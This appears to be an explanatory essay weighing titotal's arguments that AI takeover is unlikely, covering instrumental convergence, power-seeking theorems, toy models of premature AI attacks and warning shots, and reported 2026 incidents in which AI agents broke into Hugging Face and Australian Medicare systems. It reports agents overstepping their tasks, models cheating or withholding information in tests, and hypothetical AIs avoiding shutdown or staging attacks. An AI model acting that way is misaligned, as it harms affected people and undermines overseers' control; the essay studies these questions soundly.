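titotal replies that some constraints may turn up by themselves. An AI that designs doors can't spend ten thousand years on the perfect door, so the need for efficiency gives it a time limit. And if people destroy every AI that tries to kill someone, the rest may absorb "don't kill people" as a rule. The time limit is plausible. The ban on killing is shakier, because "don't kill people while somebody can still delete you" would survive the same treatment. Training can't distinguish the two rules until nobody is able to delete the AI.

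### Eight billion safe minds

titotal's favourite evidence is humanity. There are billions of general intelligences on the planet and they aren't tearing it apart for its atoms. titotal adds that, if raised to godhood, titotal wouldn't do so either. No team of safety researchers designed the human brain, and evolution still came up with something x-risk safe. In the only test we have of high-level intelligence, titotal says, instrumental convergence fails.

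On LessWrong, RobertM and Seth Herd replied that people do seek resources and survival, that they lack the power to go further, and that they evolved to cooperate. The point about power is a problem for titotal, who also uses the world's eight billion people as examples of minds that couldn't conquer the world. If they couldn't, the fact that they haven't is weak evidence of what they would do given the chance.

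The Sentinelese live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal and drive off visitors. India could take the island whenever it liked, but it forbids outsiders to go near. So an enormous gap in power doesn't have to end in extermination. However, the island has little that anyone wants, and many peoples with richer land fared worse.

As for cooperation, our ancestors lived for a very long time among people who were about as strong as they were and whose help they needed. Anyone who tried to grab everything would have faced something like the deletion valley. Developers may put AIs under the same pressure, as titotal could argue, but an AI can copy itself and may one day have no equals, unlike a human in a small band. All eight billion people also share one evolutionary history, so they are closer to one example of a safe mind than to eight billion separate examples.

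### From wanting money to wanting the world

titotal's claim that instrumental convergence fails in humans surprised one EA Forum reader, who responded, "What?! Don't people like money?" The reader pointed out that "instrumental convergence" usually refers only to the weaker version of the idea.

titotal agreed that there are two definitions and said that arguments for doom tend to slide from one to the other. The weak version is obviously true. titotal wants to eat, and money helps with that, but titotal doesn't try to acquire all the wealth on the planet and tile the universe with food.

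Thorstad makes the fullest case that the strong version is unproven, and splits the idea into three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would raise the chance of an agent achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

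Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but also cares about other people, fairness and the law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The first claim therefore doesn't imply the second, because something can serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with the rest. The step to the last claim is larger still. Most people pursue money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument for extinction depends on the last claim, but many of its defenders state only the first.

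An AI misaligned by bad training could still be harmless, for example if it slightly overvalued people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care far too little about humanity losing control, or care so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in peculiar ways. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But such agents were very simple. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that it should be saving lives.

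That exchange is the weakest evidence in the paper, because the question described the monstrous plan openly and GPT-4o only had to talk about it. Pessimists have long said that an advanced AI would understand human values and that the hard part is making it care about them. This reply is weaker than it used to be, because current models can describe what people intend by their instructions and mostly carry it out.

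Thorstad aims to show that there is no good argument for the strong claim that most AGIs will want to take over. titotal needs a much stronger conclusion, that AGIs probably won't want to.

### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues made the best-known attempt at a proof in a set of theorems about power-seeking, published in 2021. They define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, the reward it could expect to collect from then on, averaged over the goals it might have. They then prove that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards, an agent has at least as much power in a state with more options as in one with fewer. Being shut down is a state with only one option, staying shut down.

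In a simplified example, an agent can shut itself down for good, enter a left-hand room with one place to stay, or enter a right-hand room with two. It is patient enough to settle wherever the reward is highest. Across every possible assignment of four different rewards to these four outcomes, each outcome has the highest reward equally often. The agent therefore chooses the right-hand room half the time and shutdown a quarter of the time. With enough additional rooms, it almost never chooses shutdown.

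Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. With 97 states in Dreamland and the same three in the rooms, by the same count, 97% of agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. If that reasoning is right, developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would notice that the Dreamland states are all much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

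But agents don't get their values by shuffling. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shuffles of Thorstad's values would produce a criminal, but that doesn't mean Thorstad was likely to become one. This is a more exact version of titotal's complaint about throwing darts blind. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, written by someone who did a doctorate on the origins of instrumental convergence, also argues that predicting bad outcomes requires a view about how AIs tend to select plans. The article states that it is not arguing that AI is safe.

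An AI that avoids shutdown is not necessarily conquering anything. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such an AI would go on to gather resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who notes that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

These objections refute the counting argument, at least as an argument that AI will cause extinction, but they are weaker against an argument about what training rewards. If developers reward AIs for finishing long, difficult tasks, they may also be rewarding whatever helps the AIs finish, including acquiring resources and avoiding interruption. Judging how much this happens requires evidence from real AIs.

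### What today's agents do

titotal thinks real AIs are already answering it. In a 2026 comment on the EA Forum, titotal observed that people have let loose an "ungodly number" of fairly capable AI agents, often unsupervised on the open internet, and put the share that want to conquer the world at "almost zero". titotal did find it concerning that the share may not be exactly zero. But when, titotal asked, are all these different AIs supposed to turn megalomaniac at once? Would pessimists in 2015 have expected it before or after AI started cracking Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics? titotal's conclusion was that events are quickly falsifying the strong version.

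The usual reply is that we can't test a claim about very powerful systems by observing weak ones. An AI that would lose a fight with humans has no reason to start one, so both sides expect today's agents to behave. Some pessimists add that an AI that doesn't seek power will never be strong enough for the hardest tasks, and that somebody will then build one that does.

This has some merit, but it makes the strong version very hard to test before it is too late. Some pessimists also used to predict that these strategies would appear earlier, once an AI understood that it was an AI, running on a computer and surrounded by programmers. titotal has a good point against this narrower prediction, since current models can explain all of that to anyone who asks.

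In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) suspects that instrumental convergence was always too murky for anyone to draw meaningful predictions about the real world from it. If so, titotal can't have falsified it, though Arepo also thinks it performs badly on the most charitable reading.

Much of the disagreement is about how an AI gets from a goal to an action. A programming agent might recognise that ruling the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing the software, and still just write the software, because training shaped it to write code and didn't necessarily make it search for whatever action would most increase the chance that the code exists. Today's agents mostly seem to work this way. Pessimists expect agents that do search for the most effective action to win wherever competition is fierce and the tasks are open-ended, but there is not much evidence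 about that yet.

The claim that weak AIs have no reason to try also assumes that they can tell they would lose. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could leave a model with a desire for power for its own sake. If the model were also very good at hacking but very bad at judging whether a plan could work, it might carry out dangerous steps in a takeover that had no chance of succeeding. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before rational power-seeking does. The argument rests on imagined scenarios, but it supports titotal's case. If many current agents wanted power, some should be making foolish attempts to get it, so the near absence of such attempts is stronger evidence that they don't want it than the usual reply allows.

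Laboratory findings are less comforting. In 2026 tests, some models still cheat, leave out things their users need to know, or show signs of recognising that they are being tested. This behaviour belongs on the slopes of Mt Nefarious, far from wanting to enslave anyone. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) goes further and presents stories of AI developing a will to survive and commandeering resources as revealing more about us than about language models. But cheating matters to titotal's argument even without a will to survive, because the deletion valley depends on developers being able to see what an AI is doing.

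titotal has also warned against reading too much into staged tests. After somebody put language models through a game in which animals could come to harm, titotal commented that the models were probably smart enough to know that no real animals were involved. An agent that plays Grand Theft Auto well doesn't thereby love murdering policemen. By the same reasoning, a model that behaves beautifully in a test may know that nothing is at stake. Agents at work in the world are better evidence, and although almost none of them seem to want to conquer it, some have done things that nobody asked them to do.

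## Would failed attacks buy time? Simple models and the incidents of 2026

If some AIs do come to want to take over the world, titotal expects the first of them to attack too early and lose. One version of the argument assumes, as pessimists do, that most AGIs will be fanatical maximisers. Each of them then has to worry about the others as well as about humans, because an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can't share it with one that wants to fill it with staplers. Even a new version of the same AI may be an enemy if its developers have changed its goal from blue paperclips to red ones. An AI that waits will be stronger when it attacks, but it will also face more rivals.

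titotal put this into a small model in *AGI Battle Royale*, the post that Grilo ranked as the most useful of the seven. An AI's chance of final victory is its chance of beating humanity, divided by the number of AIs that would then fight over the prize. Say the chance of beating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year. If the number of contenders grows by half each year, patience pays. After six or seven years the AI is sure to beat humanity, and its overall chance has risen to nearly 7%. If the number of contenders triples each year, the overall chance drops to 0.67% after one year and 0.44% after two. The AI should then attack at once, even though it will lose 99 times out of 100. Lowering the starting odds makes no difference to that choice, so a weak AI with poor prospects has the most reason to gamble.

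titotal believes that taking over is very hard and that new AIs will appear quickly, which points to a stream of doomed attacks. The post also considers a much worse outcome, in which the AIs pool their knowledge and wait together. titotal doubts that such alliances would last. In the post's example, two AIs that both wait get 50 points each. One that betrays a waiting partner gets 51 and leaves the partner with 10, and if both attack they get 20 each. Each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But one extra point is a thin reason to start a war, and almost any penalty for treachery would remove it. An EA Forum commenter suggested that the two paperclip AIs could simply agree to make purple ones. Another replied that rivals often can't trust each other to keep a bargain, which is true of people but may be less true of machines that can inspect each other's code.

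In one of the post's scenarios, an AI that is falling behind might arrange a warning shot by getting a rival to attack and fail. The attack would kill a few hundred or a few thousand people, and frightened humans would then slow down the development of new AIs. In titotal's model, the scheme halves the AI's own odds of success once, but a slowdown after three years still doubles its overall chance, from 1% to 2%. If the slowdown comes only after six years, too many rivals already exist by then, and the AI does better to attack at once.

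### The most overconfident of a thousand

In the other version of the argument, if many AIs are plotting, the one that most underestimates the difficulty attacks first. This version doesn't require the AIs to fight each other. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) is named after a video of the online game World of Warcraft, in which a player charges at the monsters while the rest of the team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

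In the basic model, 1,000 AIs each guess how many years of preparation would give them an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and the guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, or about 7.5 years with only ten AIs. Adding AIs makes a premature attack more likely because the first attack is late enough only if every AI guesses ten years or more, and each has an even chance of doing so. The chance that they all do is one in eight with three AIs and about one in a thousand with ten.

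titotal also tried a version in which developers release better and better models over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one, and its guesses become more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature.

These results depend on the AIs making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same guess, and if that guess is cautious, none of them attacks early. Only a few companies train the strongest models, so the number of plotters could be closer to three than to a thousand, although titotal counts each version as a separate AI, which raises the number somewhat. The results also leave out the chance that a premature attack succeeds. An AI that strikes six years early presumably has less than an 80% chance of success, but a pessimist would want to know how much less.

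titotal's post includes a case where the argument fails. In it, new AI models arrive over 50 years, and the preparation they need falls from 100 years to one. Even a wildly overconfident early AI plans to wait for decades, and a later one that needs only a year wins before then. If the starting figure is 70 years, overconfident AIs attack first, as the argument predicts. The AIs win when capabilities improve quickly and the early errors are small. Capabilities have improved quickly since 2024. titotal also accepts that a sudden intelligence explosion would break the argument, and that a single laughable attack might lull people into thinking there was no threat.

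### One in a billion

A failed attack is supposed to help in two ways. People learn how the AI tried to win, watch for those methods and tighten security, which makes the next takeover harder. Safety research also gets more money and more data on what went wrong, so the next AI is less likely to seek one. titotal expects a strong reaction because the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and led to travellers taking off their shoes at airports for twenty years.

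The 2023 essay's second success story depends on these two effects and assumes that AI is naturally unsafe. When AI first becomes able to think about takeover, only one AI in a million is friendly and only one in a billion could win, so almost all are hostile and weak. Most may wait, but a few rebel openly, and investigators who examine the rest find more plots. Governments ban the design that rebelled or ban AI outright, and companies spend heavily on safety because they can't sell anything without it.

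The next design is friendly one time in a thousand. Its extra computing power would make it more dangerous, but closer monitoring cancels this out, so its chance of winning is still one in a billion. More rebellions and restrictions follow. After some major breakthroughs, half of all AIs are friendly. People use the friendly ones to design other safe AIs and catch the hostile ones, until nearly every AI is friendly and almost none could win.

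titotal doesn't say how many AIs there are, and the story depends on it. The following figures aren't in the essay. They treat each AI as an independent draw and assume that friendliness has nothing to do with the ability to win:

| Share of AIs that are friendly | Chance that at least one hostile AI could win, among a million AIs | The same chance among a billion AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
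| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.05% | 39% |

So humanity would probably survive a million AIs but not a billion. Making AIs a thousand times more likely to be friendly makes almost no difference at first, because 99.9% of them are still hostile. Until the last round, humanity survives only because it is so hard for hostile AIs to win.

However, a billion copies of an AI that can't win are closer to one independent draw than to a billion, so counting every running AI overstates the danger. But if one copy can win, so can all the others. New models are also not random draws, because developers are trying to make each one more capable. The odds stay at one in a billion only because titotal assumes that monitoring keeps up exactly with these improvements.

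Grilo instead estimated that the risk of AI causing human extinction could be as low as 1.25 in 10 billion per year. The estimate starts with AI killing one person a year and assumes that each doubling of the death toll is half as likely as the one before, because society reacts to each disaster by making a bigger one harder. There are about 33 doublings between one death and eight billion, so the answer is one divided by the world's population. If each doubling were 80% as likely as the one before, the risk would be about 1 in 1,500 per year. The figure illustrates how fast the risk can fall, as Grilo intended, but it treats extinction as the far end of a scale of accidents. An AI that hides until it can win doesn't have to cause the smaller disasters first.

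### If this one fails, people build another

RobertM doubted that there would be many warning shots. To launch an attack that fails, an AI has to be smart enough to have goals and plan for them, but not smart enough to predict that it will lose. RobertM thought this range of ability was probably very narrow, and might not exist for AIs built on language models, which come "pre-packaged with genre savviness", presumably because their training data includes stories about rogue machines.

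titotal gives two reasons to think the band is wider. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement: Richard Smalley won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later became a creationist. And an AI doesn't have to be a fool to attack against the odds. A maximiser that knows it has one chance in a million might still take it, if success means a galaxy of paperclips and waiting means deletion. That only works for the fanatics titotal doesn't expect to exist, though. The point about judgement is better, and it is strongest in a world with many different AIs.

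An EA Forum commenter argued that a premature attack shouldn't change anyone's level of concern. In the commenter's example, an AI with a 10% chance of winning attacks because it expects stronger AIs soon. The commenter reasoned that if those successors are hostile, we are doomed unless people act extremely quickly, and if they are safe, we would have been fine anyway. This argument leaves out a third case, where the successors are hostile to the weak AI but can't beat humanity either. It also assumes that the attack doesn't change which successors people build, but titotal's main point is that it does. The commenter did acknowledge that the answer might depend on whether new regulation would hold back the later AIs.

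Yudkowsky objected, in a comment in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, that if an AI doesn't destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. In his view, optimists describe an AI that fails to end the world but don't consider what happens next.

titotal replied that "the trajectories affect the endpoints", and that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the entire argument. Suppose a flawed AI kills ten million people before somebody stops it. Governments would regulate, researchers would get funding, and security would improve. If every rogue AI then meets 1,000 equally powerful safe ones, it doesn't matter how powerful AIs become, because the defenders become more powerful too. Or there is so much destruction that humanity bans AI and enforces the ban.

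titotal is right that Yudkowsky's objection can't just assume that the world learns nothing. But the 1,000 defenders assume a lot. Somebody has to know that they are safe, which is the original problem, and if they are copies of one model then a single hidden flaw could turn them all. Defence must also be about as easy as attack. A thousand honest AIs may not be able to stop one that releases a virus. titotal's own condition for victory is that takeover becomes harder faster than AI becomes more capable, and neither side has measured those two speeds.

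Seth Herd objected that titotal offers reasons for delay but no scenario for long-term survival. Herd argued that something smarter than us that keeps improving will eventually get its way, and that if it doesn't care about us, we end up dead, however slowly it happens. titotal conceded that the essay mostly targets "imminent certain doom" and otherwise answered with the gorilla and Einstein example. That is a good reply about the first fight, but humans would also have to win every later one while handing AI more and more of the economy.

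Delay would still have some value. Another LessWrong reader thought that having 50 or 70 years to work on alignment would make the situation totally different. Vladimir Nesov didn't expect a period of warning shots, but thought one could give people second chances, because they could test safety methods on AIs of roughly human ability and those methods might carry over to stronger ones.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

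In 2026, people began to have real incidents involving AI agents to argue about. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced in July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. It reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations.

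In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported.

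Whether these were warning shots depends on which of titotal's definitions one uses. In the 2023 essay, a warning shot comes from an AI that wants to kill or enslave humanity, and nobody has shown that any of these agents did. The available explanations are that the agents were trying to finish their tasks. Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent", but that comment was about OpenAI, not the models. The 2024 post uses a broader definition that includes disasters caused by well-meaning but incompetent AIs, such as a military drone that mistakes a paintball club for enemy soldiers. The 2026 incidents had a similar kind of cause, but they did far less harm than anything titotal had in mind.

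The incidents do provide evidence about detection, which titotal's argument needs. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, largely with its own AI, which fits the picture of AIs defending against other AIs. The Medicare case is much less encouraging, because a failed attack can't warn people who haven't heard about it, and Australia's government learned of the breach months later. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay.

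### Did anyone heed them?

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts extinction, agrees with titotal that any warning would come from a much weaker AI, because a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes. But it draws the opposite lesson, that people should respond to the evidence they already have instead of waiting for something starker. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that many wait anyway because the harm AI does now looks small beside the harm it might do later. A breach of a statistics portal is still small by that comparison.

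According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an event works as a warning when people quickly recognise it as the kind of evidence they already believed would prove AI dangerous, and when it suggests what to do next. An AI that hacks a government is easy to recognise, but the right response is less clear, since the same event could justify better passwords, faster disclosure or a halt to AI development.

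Australia reacted to the breach, though not swiftly. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) says the breach prompted a forensic investigation and renewed calls for stronger safeguards. Albanese raised it in a speech at the United Nations and with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But the emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays and worries in Canberra.

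Other changes that autumn are harder to attribute. Large AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House in late September, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much closer access, and in an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. titotal would expect all of this after a warning shot, but one would also expect it in a year when AI became much more capable. The White House commitments also came within a week of Albanese's announcement, which leaves little time for one to have caused the other.

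Meanwhile, developers kept releasing stronger models, as Yudkowsky had predicted in his comment. titotal could fairly answer that the prediction of a drastic response was about an AI that deliberately kills people, whereas these agents took some files.
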